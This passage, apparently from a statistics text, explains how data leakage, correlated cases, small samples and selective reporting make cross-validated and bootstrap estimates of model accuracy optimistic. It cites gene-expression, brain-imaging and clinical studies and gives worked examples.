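The classifier adds up these coincidences when it computes the distance between cases. Without selection, the squared distance between two cases, summed over 100 standardised predictors, averages about 200 whether or not they belong to the same class. After selection, it averages roughly 180 for cases in the same class and 230 for cases in different classes, so a held-out case's nearest neighbour nearly always belongs to the same class. For a new case, the chosen predictors have no connection with the class, so the two average distances are equal and the classifier is right half of the time.

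The correct version sets a fold aside first, uses the other 40 cases to choose the best 100 predictors, and tests them on the 10 held-out cases. It repeats the selection for each fold, usually choosing a different set. In the held-out cases, the chosen predictors' correlations with the class average about zero, and the expected error returns to about 50%.

Choosing the predictor afresh in each round avoids optimism, even though a predictor that separates the whole dataset well should also separate four-fifths of it and the remaining fifth. The same textbook tests this with 20 cases, 500 random predictors and a classifier that splits the cases at a cut-off on one predictor. When the classifier chooses both the predictor and the cut-off from only the 16 training cases in each round, the error averages about 50%, because success on those 16 cases carries no information about the other four.

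The leak is weaker in larger samples. Stanford's course notes *K-fold cross-validation* warn against the same mistake, using an example with 200 people and 1,000 genes, of which the analyst keeps 20, again the top 2%. With 200 cases, the strongest 2% of useless predictors have an average absolute correlation of about 0.19 with the outcome, compared with 0.37 for 50.

### The same mistake in cancer research

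Around 2000, several research teams reported that two or three genes were enough to classify tissue samples almost perfectly. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, re-examined two of the datasets behind these results. One covered 2,000 genes in 62 colon samples, 40 from tumours and 22 from normal tissue. The other covered 7,129 genes in 72 samples from two types of leukaemia.

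They first trained a support vector machine and repeatedly removed the genes with the least weight. For the colon data, they used 31 samples for this and the other 31 for testing, over 50 random splits. They computed an internal leave-one-out error after choosing the genes on all the training samples, and an external ten-fold error that repeated the gene selection in every fold. The lowest test error was 17.5%, with 26 genes. The external estimate had little bias. When they used all the samples, the internal error was too low by an estimated 10 to 15 percentage points for the colon data and 2 to 3 points for the leukaemia data, where the classes are easier to separate.

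They then built a linear classifier by adding genes one at a time. With three genes, the internal error was 6.5% for colon and zero for leukaemia, in line with the earlier publications. The external cross-validation error was about 15% for colon and 5% for leukaemia.

Ambroise and McLachlan shuffled the labels in the colon data 20 times to remove any real signal, and repeated the analysis. The internal error was still close to zero with 128 genes and around 10% with eight. The external estimate was between 40% and 45%, which is plausible for a useless classifier on these data, since guessing at random in the proportions 40 to 22 gives an error of 46%.

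In 2006, *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques for classification* described the bias as well known but still present in "a fairly large number of publications".

*Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* recommends that analysts who don't know how many predictors to keep tune that number by cross-validation. The analyst ranks the predictors separately in each training portion and uses the held-out scores to choose how many to keep. The analyst then ranks the predictors on all the data and keeps that many. Because the held-out scores were used to choose the number, an unbiased estimate of performance needs an outer cross-validation loop.

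### How much do other leaks matter?

Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, compared several leaks on the same data. They used ridge regression to predict age, reasoning-test scores and attention problems from the strength of connections between brain regions, keeping 5% of the connections. The table gives their results for one dataset of about 400 to 600 young people. The first row is the correlation between predicted and actual values without any leak, and the other rows show how much each leak changed that correlation.

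| | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Connections chosen on all the data | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| 20% of participants duplicated | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Relatives split across folds | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Covariates removed using all the data | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

Selecting connections on all the data before the split made a model with no skill at predicting attention problems appear to predict them with a correlation of 0.48. It hardly affected the prediction of age, probably because connections with a strong real signal get selected either way. This leak therefore inflates performance most when the real signal is weak. Using all the data to remove covariates made the scores worse, so leakage does not always produce optimism. Using all the data to correct for differences between scanning sites changed the correlations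 by at most 0.01.

Leaky feature selection does much less harm in ordinary tables than in the brain and gene studies, which had far more predictors to choose from and so more chance associations. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effects of leakage in 2,047 datasets and found that leaky selection had a negligible effect with typical numbers of predictors. It raised the AUC by 0.018 on average where there were many predictors per case. Of the leaks Roth ranked, choosing a model by the same score the analyst then reports did the most harm at practical dataset sizes.

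**Duplicates.** When a test record has a copy in the training data, the model is tested on data it was trained on, so the cross-validated score moves towards the apparent score. Suppose the readmissions of the 100 hospital patients are coin tosses, and a database error has stored every record twice. In ten-fold cross-validation, a record's copy lands in a different fold with probability 180/199, or about 90%. When it does, one-nearest-neighbour predicts the record's outcome correctly, so its overall accuracy is about 95% instead of 50%. A logistic regression with three predictors would gain little, because its apparent score is only slightly too good. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) tested five leaks on eight datasets and found that duplicates did the most damage with random forests. Leaked feature selection was more damaging for logistic regression and nearest neighbours.

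**Oversampling.** When an outcome is rare, analysts often add artificial cases to balance the classes. SMOTE, the best-known method, creates each one by picking a point between a real case and a similar one with the same outcome. To balance the hospital data, it would add 40 artificial readmitted patients to the 30 real ones. If the analyst does this before making the folds, the training data will contain near-copies of many held-out patients, labelled with the correct outcome.

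*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes a 2021 review of more than 20 studies of preterm birth, whose near-perfect scores fell sharply once the reviewers split the data before oversampling. The 2026 paper also checked 71 papers that propose oversampling methods. Only 34 state that they resampled only the training data, 36 don't specify what they resampled, and one gives numbers of artificial cases that imply it oversampled the whole dataset. Giving the rare cases more weight in the fit is safer because it adds no records. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) compared weighting with SMOTE, an oversampling method, on data about customers leaving a telephone company. With the same leaky order of steps, it found inflated scores only with SMOTE.

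**Target encoding** replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of the people in it. If the analyst computes the averages on all the data, each patient's own outcome becomes part of a predictor. Suppose outcomes are coin tosses and each postcode has two patients. Half the time the two outcomes match, and the average of 0 or 1 reveals both. Otherwise the average is 0.5 and the model has to guess, so it can reach an accuracy of 75% overall. With ten patients per postcode it can still reach 62%. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents a software package for detecting leakage, gives an extreme example with several records per person. Adding each person's average outcome as a predictor raised the cross-validated AUC from 0.54 to 0.92. Keeping each person's records in the same fold could not prevent this, because the new column already contained the held-out outcomes.

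**Imputation.** Filling in missing values causes the same problem if the method uses the outcome. Suppose blood pressure averages 150 among readmitted patients and 140 among the others, and the analyst fills each gap with the average for the patient's outcome group. The filled-in values are then exactly 150 for readmitted patients and exactly 140 for the others. A decision tree can isolate those two numbers and recover those patients' outcomes. Logistic regression with a single coefficient for blood pressure can use only the general tendency of readmitted patients to have higher values.

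Scaling a feature by subtracting the mean of all 100 patients and dividing by their standard deviation uses no outcomes, and one patient has little influence on either number. It has no effect on the predictions of logistic regression without a penalty, because the coefficients adjust to the new scale. Penalised and distance-based methods depend on the scale, but Roth found that fitting scalers or encoders on the full data changed the AUC by at most 0.005 in all nine conditions tested.

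*On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) disputes the view of many statisticians that preprocessing that ignores the outcome, such as keeping only the predictors with the highest variance, is always safe before the split. Analysts can avoid the question by putting such steps inside the folds, which takes little extra work.

### Leaks that moving a step cannot fix

Analysts sometimes include predictors that would not be available when the model is in use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Such a predictor reveals the outcome in every fold, however carefully the analyst arranges the steps, so detecting the problem requires knowledge of the subject.

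Removing difficult cases before the split can also make cross-validation optimistic. Kapoor and Narayanan describe an autism study that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Ambroise and McLachlan found that the selection bias in the colon data almost disappeared when they deleted six samples with doubtful labels. They did not count this as a success, since any classifier should do well once the hard cases are gone.

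### When cases are related

Leakage can occur even when every step stays inside the folds, if the cases are not independent. Suppose researchers record brain waves from 30 people, cut each recording into 20 short segments, and label each segment with the person's diagnosis. If they randomly split the 600 segments into ten folds, each held-out segment has, on average, 17 other segments from the same person in the training data.

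Now suppose the diagnoses are assigned by coin toss, but each person's brain waves have a distinctive pattern. A nearest-neighbour classifier will match a held-out segment to another one from the same person and copy its label. Its cross-validated accuracy will be close to 100%, although its accuracy on new people would be 50%. A linear model with three coefficients cannot store a separate label for each of 30 people, so its accuracy is inflated much less. The flexible model therefore scores higher on random folds even if neither model can diagnose anyone.

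Grouped folds solve this by assigning people, rather than segments, to folds, so all of a person's records stay on the same side of every split. Likewise, both eyes of one patient belong in the same fold. Baygin and colleagues point out that the 600 segments provide only 30 independent cases for claims about new people. Leave-one-out does not help, because it removes one segment and leaves the person's other 19 in training. The analyst can leave out one person at a time instead. Repeating random segment-level splits many times gives a stable average, but it still estimates performance on people already in the training data. If the analyst also tunes the model, the inner folds usually need the same grouping.

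The same problem can arise when training and test patients share hospitals or scanners. Suppose two equally large hospitals contribute data, and 80% of patients at one have the disease but only 20% at the other. A model that only identifies the hospital, for instance from the appearance of its scans, has an AUC of 0.80 on these data but would be useless at a third hospital. Leaving out one hospital at a time tests for this, though the result is very uncertain when there are only a few hospitals.

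Autism research suggests that measured performance can depend a lot on how a model is tested. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* notes that studies combining brain scans with questionnaires report accuracies of 95% to 100%. In a blind competition, where entrants could not see the test data, the best entries had an AUC of about 0.80, which fell to 0.72 at a site added later. Questionnaires about behaviour may partly restate the diagnosis, so the splits probably don't explain the whole gap.

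For data collected over time, the analyst trains on earlier records and tests on later ones, then moves the boundary forward and repeats. Random folds would let the model learn from the days just before and after each held-out record, though the later days would be unavailable in real forecasting. Roth estimated that this temporal leakage raised the AUC by 0.023 on average in datasets with genuine timestamps, but there were only 14 of these. The effect was close to zero in data without real drift. For spatial data, the analyst holds out whole regions because nearby locations resemble each other.

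Rosenblatt and colleagues compared random folds with grouped folds, which keep twins together, in 563 pairs of twins. Random folds raised the correlation between predicted and actual values by 0.04 for age and by 0.02 for reasoning and attention problems. These effects may be small partly because ridge regression is a linear method and each participant had only one relative in the data. Duplicating participants in the same study had a much larger effect, as the table shows.

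Comparing random folds with grouped folds takes a lot of data. In samples of 100 people, ignoring family structure changed the correlation for reasoning by between −0.34 and +0.25 in single runs. With 400 people, the range was −0.12 to +0.13. Finding no difference in a small study therefore doesn't rule out a leak.

The folds should hold out whatever will be new when the model is in use. Random folds can be right if a hospital will use the model to monitor patients it already has records for, because testing on new patients would be harder than the model's actual task.

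### How common is leakage?

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together found leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024, their running list at Princeton, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. The proportion of affected papers varies widely. Reviewers found that training and test data were not independent in 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers, 13 of 18 in one area of molecular biology, and all 17 in satellite imaging. In genomics, 23 of 41 papers selected features using the training and test data together.

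The total of 648 papers does not measure how often cross-validation leaks. Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage broadly enough to include papers with no test data at all, which report apparent performance. This problem appears in 14 of the 41 reviews, covering 228 of the papers. One review of legal research contributes another 156. The list also includes only reviews that found errors, so it cannot give an overall rate. But most reviewers read the papers and not the code, so they probably missed some leaks.

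Kapoor and Narayanan also examined what happens to scientific claims when leaks are removed, using 12 papers that predicted civil wars, tested their models on separate data, and shared complete data and code. They found errors in four of the papers, the same four that claimed complex models such as random forests were far better than logistic regression. One paper imputed the training and test data together, two wrongly reused an imputed dataset, and one used proxies for the outcome as predictors.

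Correcting the errors left the complex models no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The leaks had affected logistic regression too, but the complex models had fitted the false patterns more closely. Researchers had designed the logistic models to explain past wars, without trying to make them predict well.

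## How far can a single cross-validated score be from the truth by chance?

A cross-validated score can be unbiased and still be far from the truth, because it comes from one limited set of patients. If a model classifies 70 of 100 held-out patients correctly and the 100 results are independent, the standard error of its accuracy is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/100}$, or 4.6 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 61% to 79%. Chance lowers scores about as often as it raises them, so it causes no optimism on average unless researchers report mainly the scores it has raised.

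Cross-validated scores vary more in practice than this formula implies. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) compared cross-validated accuracies with accuracies on 10,000 new cases, using simulated data on which a classifier is right 75% of the time. Separate tests on brain scans gave errors of at least 10 percentage points in both directions. The table shows the range that should contain about 90% of errors, in percentage points.

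| Cases | If results were independent | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −15 to +12 | ±15 |
| 100 | ±7 | ±10 |
| 300 | ±4 | ±6 |
| 1,000 | ±2 | ±3 |

Many studies are small enough for chance error to matter. Nearly a quarter of the studies covered by *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, a 2026 review, had fewer than 100 participants. According to the review, many of the reported differences between competing models are no larger than chance variation.

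### The average model and the model in hand

For least squares, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to many samples, not the error of the final model. Bates and colleagues prove this in two steps.

If the analyst adds half a unit to every patient's outcome for each year of age, the age coefficient in every fold's model rises by 0.5. The predictions then rise by exactly as much as the outcomes, so the held-out errors stay the same. Adding any other linear combination of the predictors to the outcomes also leaves these errors unchanged. The cross-validated error therefore depends only on the residuals, the part of the outcomes that the full model leaves unexplained.

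Second, if the linear model is correct and the noise is normal with constant variance, the residuals are independent of the fitted coefficients. Given the predictor values, the cross-validated error depends only on the residuals and the final model's true error depends only on the coefficients, so the two errors are independent. If a second hospital had patients with identical predictor values but new outcomes, its cross-validated error would estimate the true error of the first hospital's model just as well as the first hospital's own.

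A cross-validated score can be almost as close to the true error of the model in hand as to the average true error of models fitted to samples of the same size. With 100 cases, 20 parameters and a noise variance of 1, the true errors of fitted models average 1.25 and have a standard deviation of about 0.09. The leave-one-out estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.20. It is therefore typically about 0.20 from the average error and 0.22 from the error of the model in hand, so most of the uncertainty comes from variation in the estimate.

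The theorem applies only to least squares. In simulations, Bates and colleagues found a weak correlation between the cross-validated error and the fitted model's own error for both logistic regression and penalised models.

*A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the error of a particular model trained on one part of the data. The estimate is a weighted average of that model's score on the remaining cases and the average score over many other random splits. The model's own score gets more weight when it is precise, or when models from different splits vary a lot in quality.

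A test of the combined estimate used 300 records of hourly bicycle rentals, 80 to train a random forest and 220 to test it. The true squared error was about 17,700. The single split was off by 2,050 on average, ordinary cross-validation by 2,040, and the two versions of the combined estimate by 1,925 and 1,940. The better version was off by about 6% less than the single split or ordinary cross-validation. The combined estimate's 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 96% of the time on these data, but only 85% to 95% of the time in simulations.

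Cross-validation can estimate the false-alarm and missed-case rates of linear classifiers less accurately than the apparent rates do. Huang proved that the error in the cross-validated rates shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of cases, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for the apparent rates. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many cases for the cross-validated rates and four times as many for the apparent rates.

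Huang's alternative, cross-audit projection, starts from the final model's apparent error and corrects it for optimism. In each fold, the analyst measures optimism as the temporary model's held-out error minus its apparent error, then scales it down to the full sample size. Since the optimism shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/3}$, the scaling factor for ten folds should be about $0.9^{2/3}$, or 0.93. In Huang's simulation with one feature, the corrected error rates were closer to the truth than the cross-validated ones.

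### Why the usual interval is too narrow

Analysts often calculate a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the held-out losses by $\sqrt n$. Bates and colleagues tested this method with 90 cases and 1,000 predictors, only four of which affected the outcome. They fitted a logistic regression with a fixed lasso penalty and calculated 90% intervals for its error rate. The intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

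The calculation treats the losses as independent, although each patient helps to train the models that predict most of the others. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, showed that the true variance depends on three quantities. These are the variance of a single loss, $s^2$, the covariance of two losses in the same fold, $c_1$, and the covariance of two losses in different folds, $c_2$. With $m$ cases in each fold, the variance of the cross-validated error is

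$$\frac{1}{n}\big[s^2 + (m-1)\,c_1 + (n-m)\,c_2\big].$$

Tiny covariances matter because there are so many pairs of losses. For a model with 70% accuracy on 100 patients, $s^2$ is 0.21. If every pair of losses has a correlation of 0.01, both covariances are 0.0021 and the variance almost doubles, which raises the standard error from 4.6 to 6.5 percentage points. In the example with 90 cases, an average correlation of less than 0.02 would be enough to explain the narrow intervals.

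Estimating the two covariances from the data would help, but Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula based on one cross-validation run can give an unbiased estimate of the variance for every distribution. An analyst can average the squared losses, the products of losses from the same fold, and the products of losses from different folds. If the expected loss is $\mu$, these averages have expected values of $s^2 + \mu^2$, $c_1 + \mu^2$ and $c_2 + \mu^2$.

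For $n$ patients in folds of size $m$, estimating the variance of the score requires averages of the squared losses, the products of losses within a fold, and the products of losses across folds, weighted by $1/n$, $(m-1)/n$ and $(n-m)/n$. Because these weights add up to 1, the result also includes $\mu^2$, the square of the expected loss. Removing it would require weights that add up to zero. Repeating cross-validation with new folds does not solve the problem, because every run uses the same patients.

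Covariance between folds can contribute about as much to the variance of a cross-validated score as the variance of the individual losses does. Bengio and Grandvalet found this when they fitted least-squares regressions with 30 predictors to data containing outliers, even with up to 20 cases per parameter.

### A wider interval, also called nested cross-validation

The theorem rules out an unbiased estimate from a single run, but Bates and colleagues proposed a way to learn more by rerunning cross-validation on parts of the data.

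1. The analyst sets aside one of ten folds and runs nine-fold cross-validation on the rest.
2. The analyst fits the model to all nine remaining folds and computes its average loss on the fold set aside.
3. The analyst squares the difference between the two results, then subtracts the variance that comes from testing on such a small fold.
4. The analyst repeats this for every fold and many reshuffles, and averages the results. The average estimates the squared error of cross-validation, and its square root replaces the usual standard error.

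Bates and colleagues call this nested cross-validation, but the name also refers to a tuning procedure in which the inner loop chooses a model and the outer loop scores it. Their method uses the inner loop only for comparison with the outer loop, which determines how wide the interval should be. A paper that reports "nested cross-validation" may have used either method, and neither provides the benefits of the other.

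In the setting with 90 cases, the new 90% intervals were about 1.5 times as wide as the usual ones and missed the fitted model's error 13% of the time, when they should miss it 10% of the time. The table gives other results for 90% intervals. Its last row uses real data on crime rates in American communities.

| Model and data | Usual interval misses | New interval misses | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|
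| Logistic regression, 100 cases, 20 predictors | 18% | 8% | 1.2 |
| Lasso, 50 cases, 500 predictors | 22% | 12% | 1.3 |
| Lasso, 100 cases, 500 predictors | 27% | 5% | 1.9 |
| Lasso, 50 communities, 99 predictors | 24% | 14% | 2.8 |

The method needs about 1,000 times as many model fits as ordinary cross-validation. Those fits took about ten seconds in the 90-case example but would be impractical for a large neural network. Bates and colleagues expect the usual intervals to work better with more cases per predictor and stronger penalties. But even with ten cases per predictor, the usual intervals for a linear model missed about one and a half times as often as they should.

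### Two ways each case affects the score

*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) explains how the design of the splits affects the score's variance. Each case influences the score through its own loss when it is held out and through the models it helps to train. An unusual patient may be hard to predict and also distort the predictions for other patients.

Let $v_i$ be case $i$'s share of all the testing and $w_i$ its share of all the training. For a metric that averages over cases, such as squared error, the main part of the variance in large samples is

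$$V_{\text{test}}\sum_i v_i^2 + V_{\text{train}}\sum_i w_i^2 + 2C\sum_i v_i w_i.$$

$V_{\text{test}}$ and $V_{\text{train}}$ measure how much the two influences vary from case to case, and $C$ is their covariance. The splits affect only the weights. For a given training set size, the variance is lowest when every weight is $1/n$. K-fold cross-validation gives these weights because it tests every case once and trains on it $K-1$ times.

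Repeated random splitting does not test every patient equally often. With ten random splits that each hold out 10% of the patients, about 35% of patients are never tested and others are tested several times. The testing term is then 1.9 times as large as in ten-fold cross-validation, although both methods fit ten models. With 100 random splits, it is still 9% larger than in ten-fold cross-validation.

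The usual standard error accounts for $V_{\text{test}}/n$ but omits the formula's two terms that involve training. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulations, those terms made up 45% of the main part of the variance for the Brier score. They vanish in large samples if the model minimises the same smooth loss that the analyst reports, as when logistic regression is scored by its own log-likelihood.

Changing K changes the size of the training sets but not the weights, so the main part of the variance is usually the same for any number of folds. This contradicts the common belief that leave-one-out has high variance because its training sets overlap so much. Under conditions that O'Connell and Speiser consider typical, leave-one-out has the lowest variance of any K. With 250 simulated cases, the variance of both squared error and the Brier score fell steadily as the number of folds increased from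 two to five, ten and leave-one-out.

The main part of the variance can also be zero. When a classifier is trained on coin-toss labels, no case by itself has a predictable effect on the error rate, so all the variance comes from combinations of cases. The result about K therefore doesn't apply to the random-label experiments by Rao and colleagues, in which leave-one-out scores varied more than independent results would.

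The AUC is another exception, because it compares pairs of patients. If an analyst calculates it within each fold, it uses only pairs in the same fold. Of the 2,100 pairs in the hospital data, splitting into ten folds leaves only 210, and splitting into five leaves 420. More folds can therefore make the AUC noisier, and in O'Connell and Speiser's simulations the AUC varied less with five folds than with ten.

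The spread between repeated runs of K-fold cross-validation reflects only the choice of folds, so it is usually much too small to use as a standard error. The standard error across folds also tends to be too small. In Varoquaux's simulations, intervals based on it were at best 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. *Validating the validation*, which adapted those simulations to the AUC, also concluded that cross-validation underestimates its own error.

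### How selective reporting turns chance into optimism

Suppose many teams try to diagnose a disease from brain scans, and half of the people they study have it. Every team's model has a true accuracy of 60%. Each team's estimate of that accuracy is unbiased, but journals publish only estimates significantly above 50%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The table shows what readers would see, assuming independent results and normally distributed errors.

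| Cases per study | Studies published | Average published accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29% | 70.6% |
| 100 | 64% | 62.9% |
| 300 | 97% | 60.2% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 60.0% |

If only significant results are published, small studies will appear more accurate than large ones even when no team has made a mistake. If a model's true accuracy is 60% and it is tested on 30 cases, it has to score above 65% to be significantly better than chance, so every published score is at least five points too high.

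Researchers can also select results before submitting a paper by trying several analyses and reporting the best. Small samples make this easier, as Varoquaux showed with scans of one person looking at faces and places. Varoquaux swapped the labels in every other session, so that the expected accuracy was 50%, and then tried almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, feature selection and smoothing. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. With six sessions, the highest score was 57%, and with four it was 71%. Some of this variation may come from real changes between sessions, such as the person's attention drifting.

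Researchers can also treat round numbers as targets. They often call an AUC "good" or "excellent" if it passes 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) examined AUC values in PubMed abstracts for signs that researchers reanalyse their data until the AUC passes such a threshold, and concluded that some do.

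### Do smaller studies report higher accuracies?

Varoquaux combined several reviews of brain-imaging research, covering 642 studies with a median of 89 cases. Reported accuracy generally fell as sample size rose, even though models usually improve with more training data. Depression research was an exception, but none of those studies was large.

Larger depression studies have since shown the same pattern. According to *From multivariate methods to an AI ecosystem*, many small studies had reported accuracies above 80% or 90%, but the winning entry in a competition with 2,240 participants reached only 65%.

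*Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* shows how high accuracy can rise by chance in small studies. A classifier trained and tested on 1,868 people, half of them with depression, was 61% accurate. The researchers drew many smaller samples from the same people to imitate small studies. The highest accuracy was 95% in samples of 20 and 75% in samples of 100. Both are about three standard errors above 61%, as expected for the highest of many samples.

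The same researchers found that a large dataset protects against such errors only when the test set is large. The score of a model trained on 1,000 people but tested on 20 still has a standard error of about 11 points.

Chance and selective publication could therefore explain very high accuracies in samples of 20 or 30, but they are a less convincing explanation in samples of 100. If the true accuracy is 61%, only about one in 1,000 studies of that size would reach 80% by chance, even with Varoquaux's wider error ranges. Journals would have to reject an implausible number of studies for many published ones to have such high scores.

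Biased validation is probably another reason that smaller studies report higher accuracies. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* found this trend in studies of autism, and its simulations showed that K-fold cross-validation can be strongly biased when it does not properly control overfitting. Selection optimism and leaked feature selection both inflate scores more in small samples, so they would produce the trend even if every study were published.

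Prediction may also be harder in larger studies because they often combine several hospitals and scanners and include a wider range of patients, whereas a small study may compare clear-cut cases with very healthy volunteers. Varoquaux considers this possible but notes that few researchers have compared large, varied groups with small, uniform ones using the same analysis. One exception, a study of autism, found that combining data from different sites improved prediction.

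Evidence from other fields is weaker. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a 2026 review, found a rank correlation of −0.22 between sample size and accuracy across 209 studies. The link remained after adjustment for data type and validation method, but the full statistical model explained only 13% of the variation in accuracy. The review warns against concluding that sample size causes the differences in accuracy.

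In the review *Prediction models for prolonged air leak after pulmonary surgery*, only four studies reported AUCs above 0.90, and each had between 82 and 539 patients. Two larger studies, with 6,236 and 30,926 patients, reported AUCs of 0.68 and 0.71. The reviewers attribute this pattern to overfitting. Overfitting directly inflates apparent scores, which are measured on the training data, but it would inflate cross-validated scores only if selection or leakage had also occurred.

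## How well does the bootstrap correct for optimism in small samples?

The bootstrap estimates how much overfitting has raised a model's apparent score, and the analyst subtracts that amount. Harrell's correction is the usual version in medical research. It works well for ordinary regression with ten or more events per parameter. In smaller samples it leaves some optimism, and with flexible methods such as random forests it can leave a lot.

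### Harrell's correction step by step

For the 100 hospital patients and the C-statistic, the method runs as follows.

1. The analyst runs the whole modelling procedure on all 100 patients and computes the apparent C-statistic.
2. The analyst draws 100 patients at random with replacement. Some patients appear in this resample several times and others not at all.
3. The analyst repeats the whole procedure on the resample, including any tuning and choice of predictors.
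4. The analyst computes the new model's C-statistic on the resample and on the original 100 patients, and records the difference.
5. The analyst repeats steps 2 to 4 at least 100 times and subtracts the average difference from the apparent C-statistic.

The bootstrap treats each resample as the study sample and the original data as the population. In *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods*, Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues (2021) applied the correction to data from 2,188 heart-attack patients, 135 of whom died within 30 days. A logistic model with eight predictors had an apparent C-statistic of 0.819, and one with 17 predictors had 0.832. The correction lowered these to 0.810 and 0.811. The nine extra predictors raised the apparent C-statistic by 0.013 but the corrected one by only 0.001.

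### Why some optimism remains

A bootstrap resample of $n$ patients leaves out any particular patient with probability $(1 - 1/n)^n$, or about 36.8%, so it contains about 63.2% of the patients on average. A model fitted to the resample has therefore already trained on most of the original patients. Its score on the original data is too high, which makes the estimated optimism too low.

The problem is worst for a method that memorises its training data. Suppose the outcomes are coin tosses and the analyst uses the one-nearest-neighbour classifier. Its apparent accuracy is 100%, and so is the accuracy of each refitted model on its own resample. On the original data, each refitted model correctly classifies the 63.2% of patients it trained on and half of the rest, so its accuracy is 81.6%. The estimated optimism is therefore 18.4 percentage points and the corrected accuracy is 81.6%, and drawing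 more resamples does not bring this estimate closer to the true accuracy of 50%.

Logistic regression with a few predictors cannot memorise patients, so the bootstrap leaves much less optimism uncorrected than it does for models that can. A resample also has fewer distinct patients than the original data, so a model fitted to it overfits more, which partly offsets the effect of the overlap between the two datasets. Park and Lee (2026), in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*, calculated the net effect when the number of predictors grows in proportion to the number of patients. If half of the patients have the event and the predictors carry almost no signal, about 29% of the optimism in the AUC remains after correction, however many resamples the analyst draws.

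A rough calculation shows where the 29% comes from. With 20 patients per predictor, chance differences between events and non-events give a useless model an apparent AUC of about 0.626, an excess of 0.126 over 0.5. Resampling adds a second chance pattern of about the same size. Together, the two patterns raise the excess by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, so a model refitted to the resample has an AUC of about 0.678 on that resample. The refitted model follows both patterns equally, but only the first is present in the original data, so its excess there is 0.126 divided by $\sqrt 2$ and its AUC is about 0.589. The estimated optimism is the difference between these two AUCs, 0.089. Subtracting it from 0.626 gives a corrected AUC of 0.537 instead of 0.5, which leaves 29% of the original excess. The corrected calibration slope in this setting is about 0.5, although the true slope is zero.

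Park and Lee also evaluated 48 settings with real signal. In ten, the resamples had too few distinct patients for ordinary logistic regression to give finite coefficients. In the other 38, the corrected AUC was always too high, by up to 0.101. The Brier score was less affected, with an error below 5% of its true value. These results are large-sample limits for normally distributed predictors, so they show that the bias can persist in principle but don't measure its size in a typical study.

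### Estimators that allow for the overlap

Efron's .632 estimator, from 1983, also scores each new model on the patients its resample missed. This out-of-sample score, $S_{\text{out}}$, has no overlap, but it tends to be pessimistic because each model has trained on only about 63 distinct patients out of 100. The estimator therefore mixes it with the apparent score, $S_{\text{app}}$:

$$S_{.632} = 0.368\,S_{\text{app}} + 0.632\,S_{\text{out}}.$$

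The mixture is still too high when the apparent score is almost meaningless. For the nearest-neighbour classifier it gives $0.368 \times 100 + 0.632 \times 50$, or 68.4%. In 1997 Efron and Tibshirani proposed the .632+ estimator, which gives the out-of-sample score more weight when the model overfits more. It measures overfitting by

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{out}} - S_{\text{app}}}{\gamma - S_{\text{app}}}, \qquad w = \frac{0.632}{1 - 0.368R}, \qquad S_{.632+} = (1-w)\,S_{\text{app}} + w\,S_{\text{out}}.$$

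Here $\gamma$ is the score the model would get if its predictions had no connection with the outcomes. For the C-statistic it is 0.5. For a loss, *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024) defines it as the average loss over all pairings of one patient's prediction with any patient's outcome. If 30% of patients return to hospital and a model predicts that 20% will, the no-information error rate is $0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.3$, or 38%.

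Suppose a model has an apparent C-statistic of 0.90 and an out-of-sample C-statistic of 0.70. The .632 estimate is $0.368 \times 0.90 + 0.632 \times 0.70 = 0.774$. For .632+, $R = (0.70 - 0.90)/(0.50 - 0.90) = 0.5$, which raises the weight $w$ from 0.632 to 0.775 and lowers the estimate to 0.745. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, $R$ and $w$ both equal 1, and the estimate is the correct 50%.

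Park and Lee avoid resampling altogether. They fit the logistic model once and move each patient's log-odds, $\hat\eta_i$, away from that patient's own outcome:

$$\tilde\eta_i = \hat\eta_i + \hat\lambda(\hat\pi_i - y_i).$$

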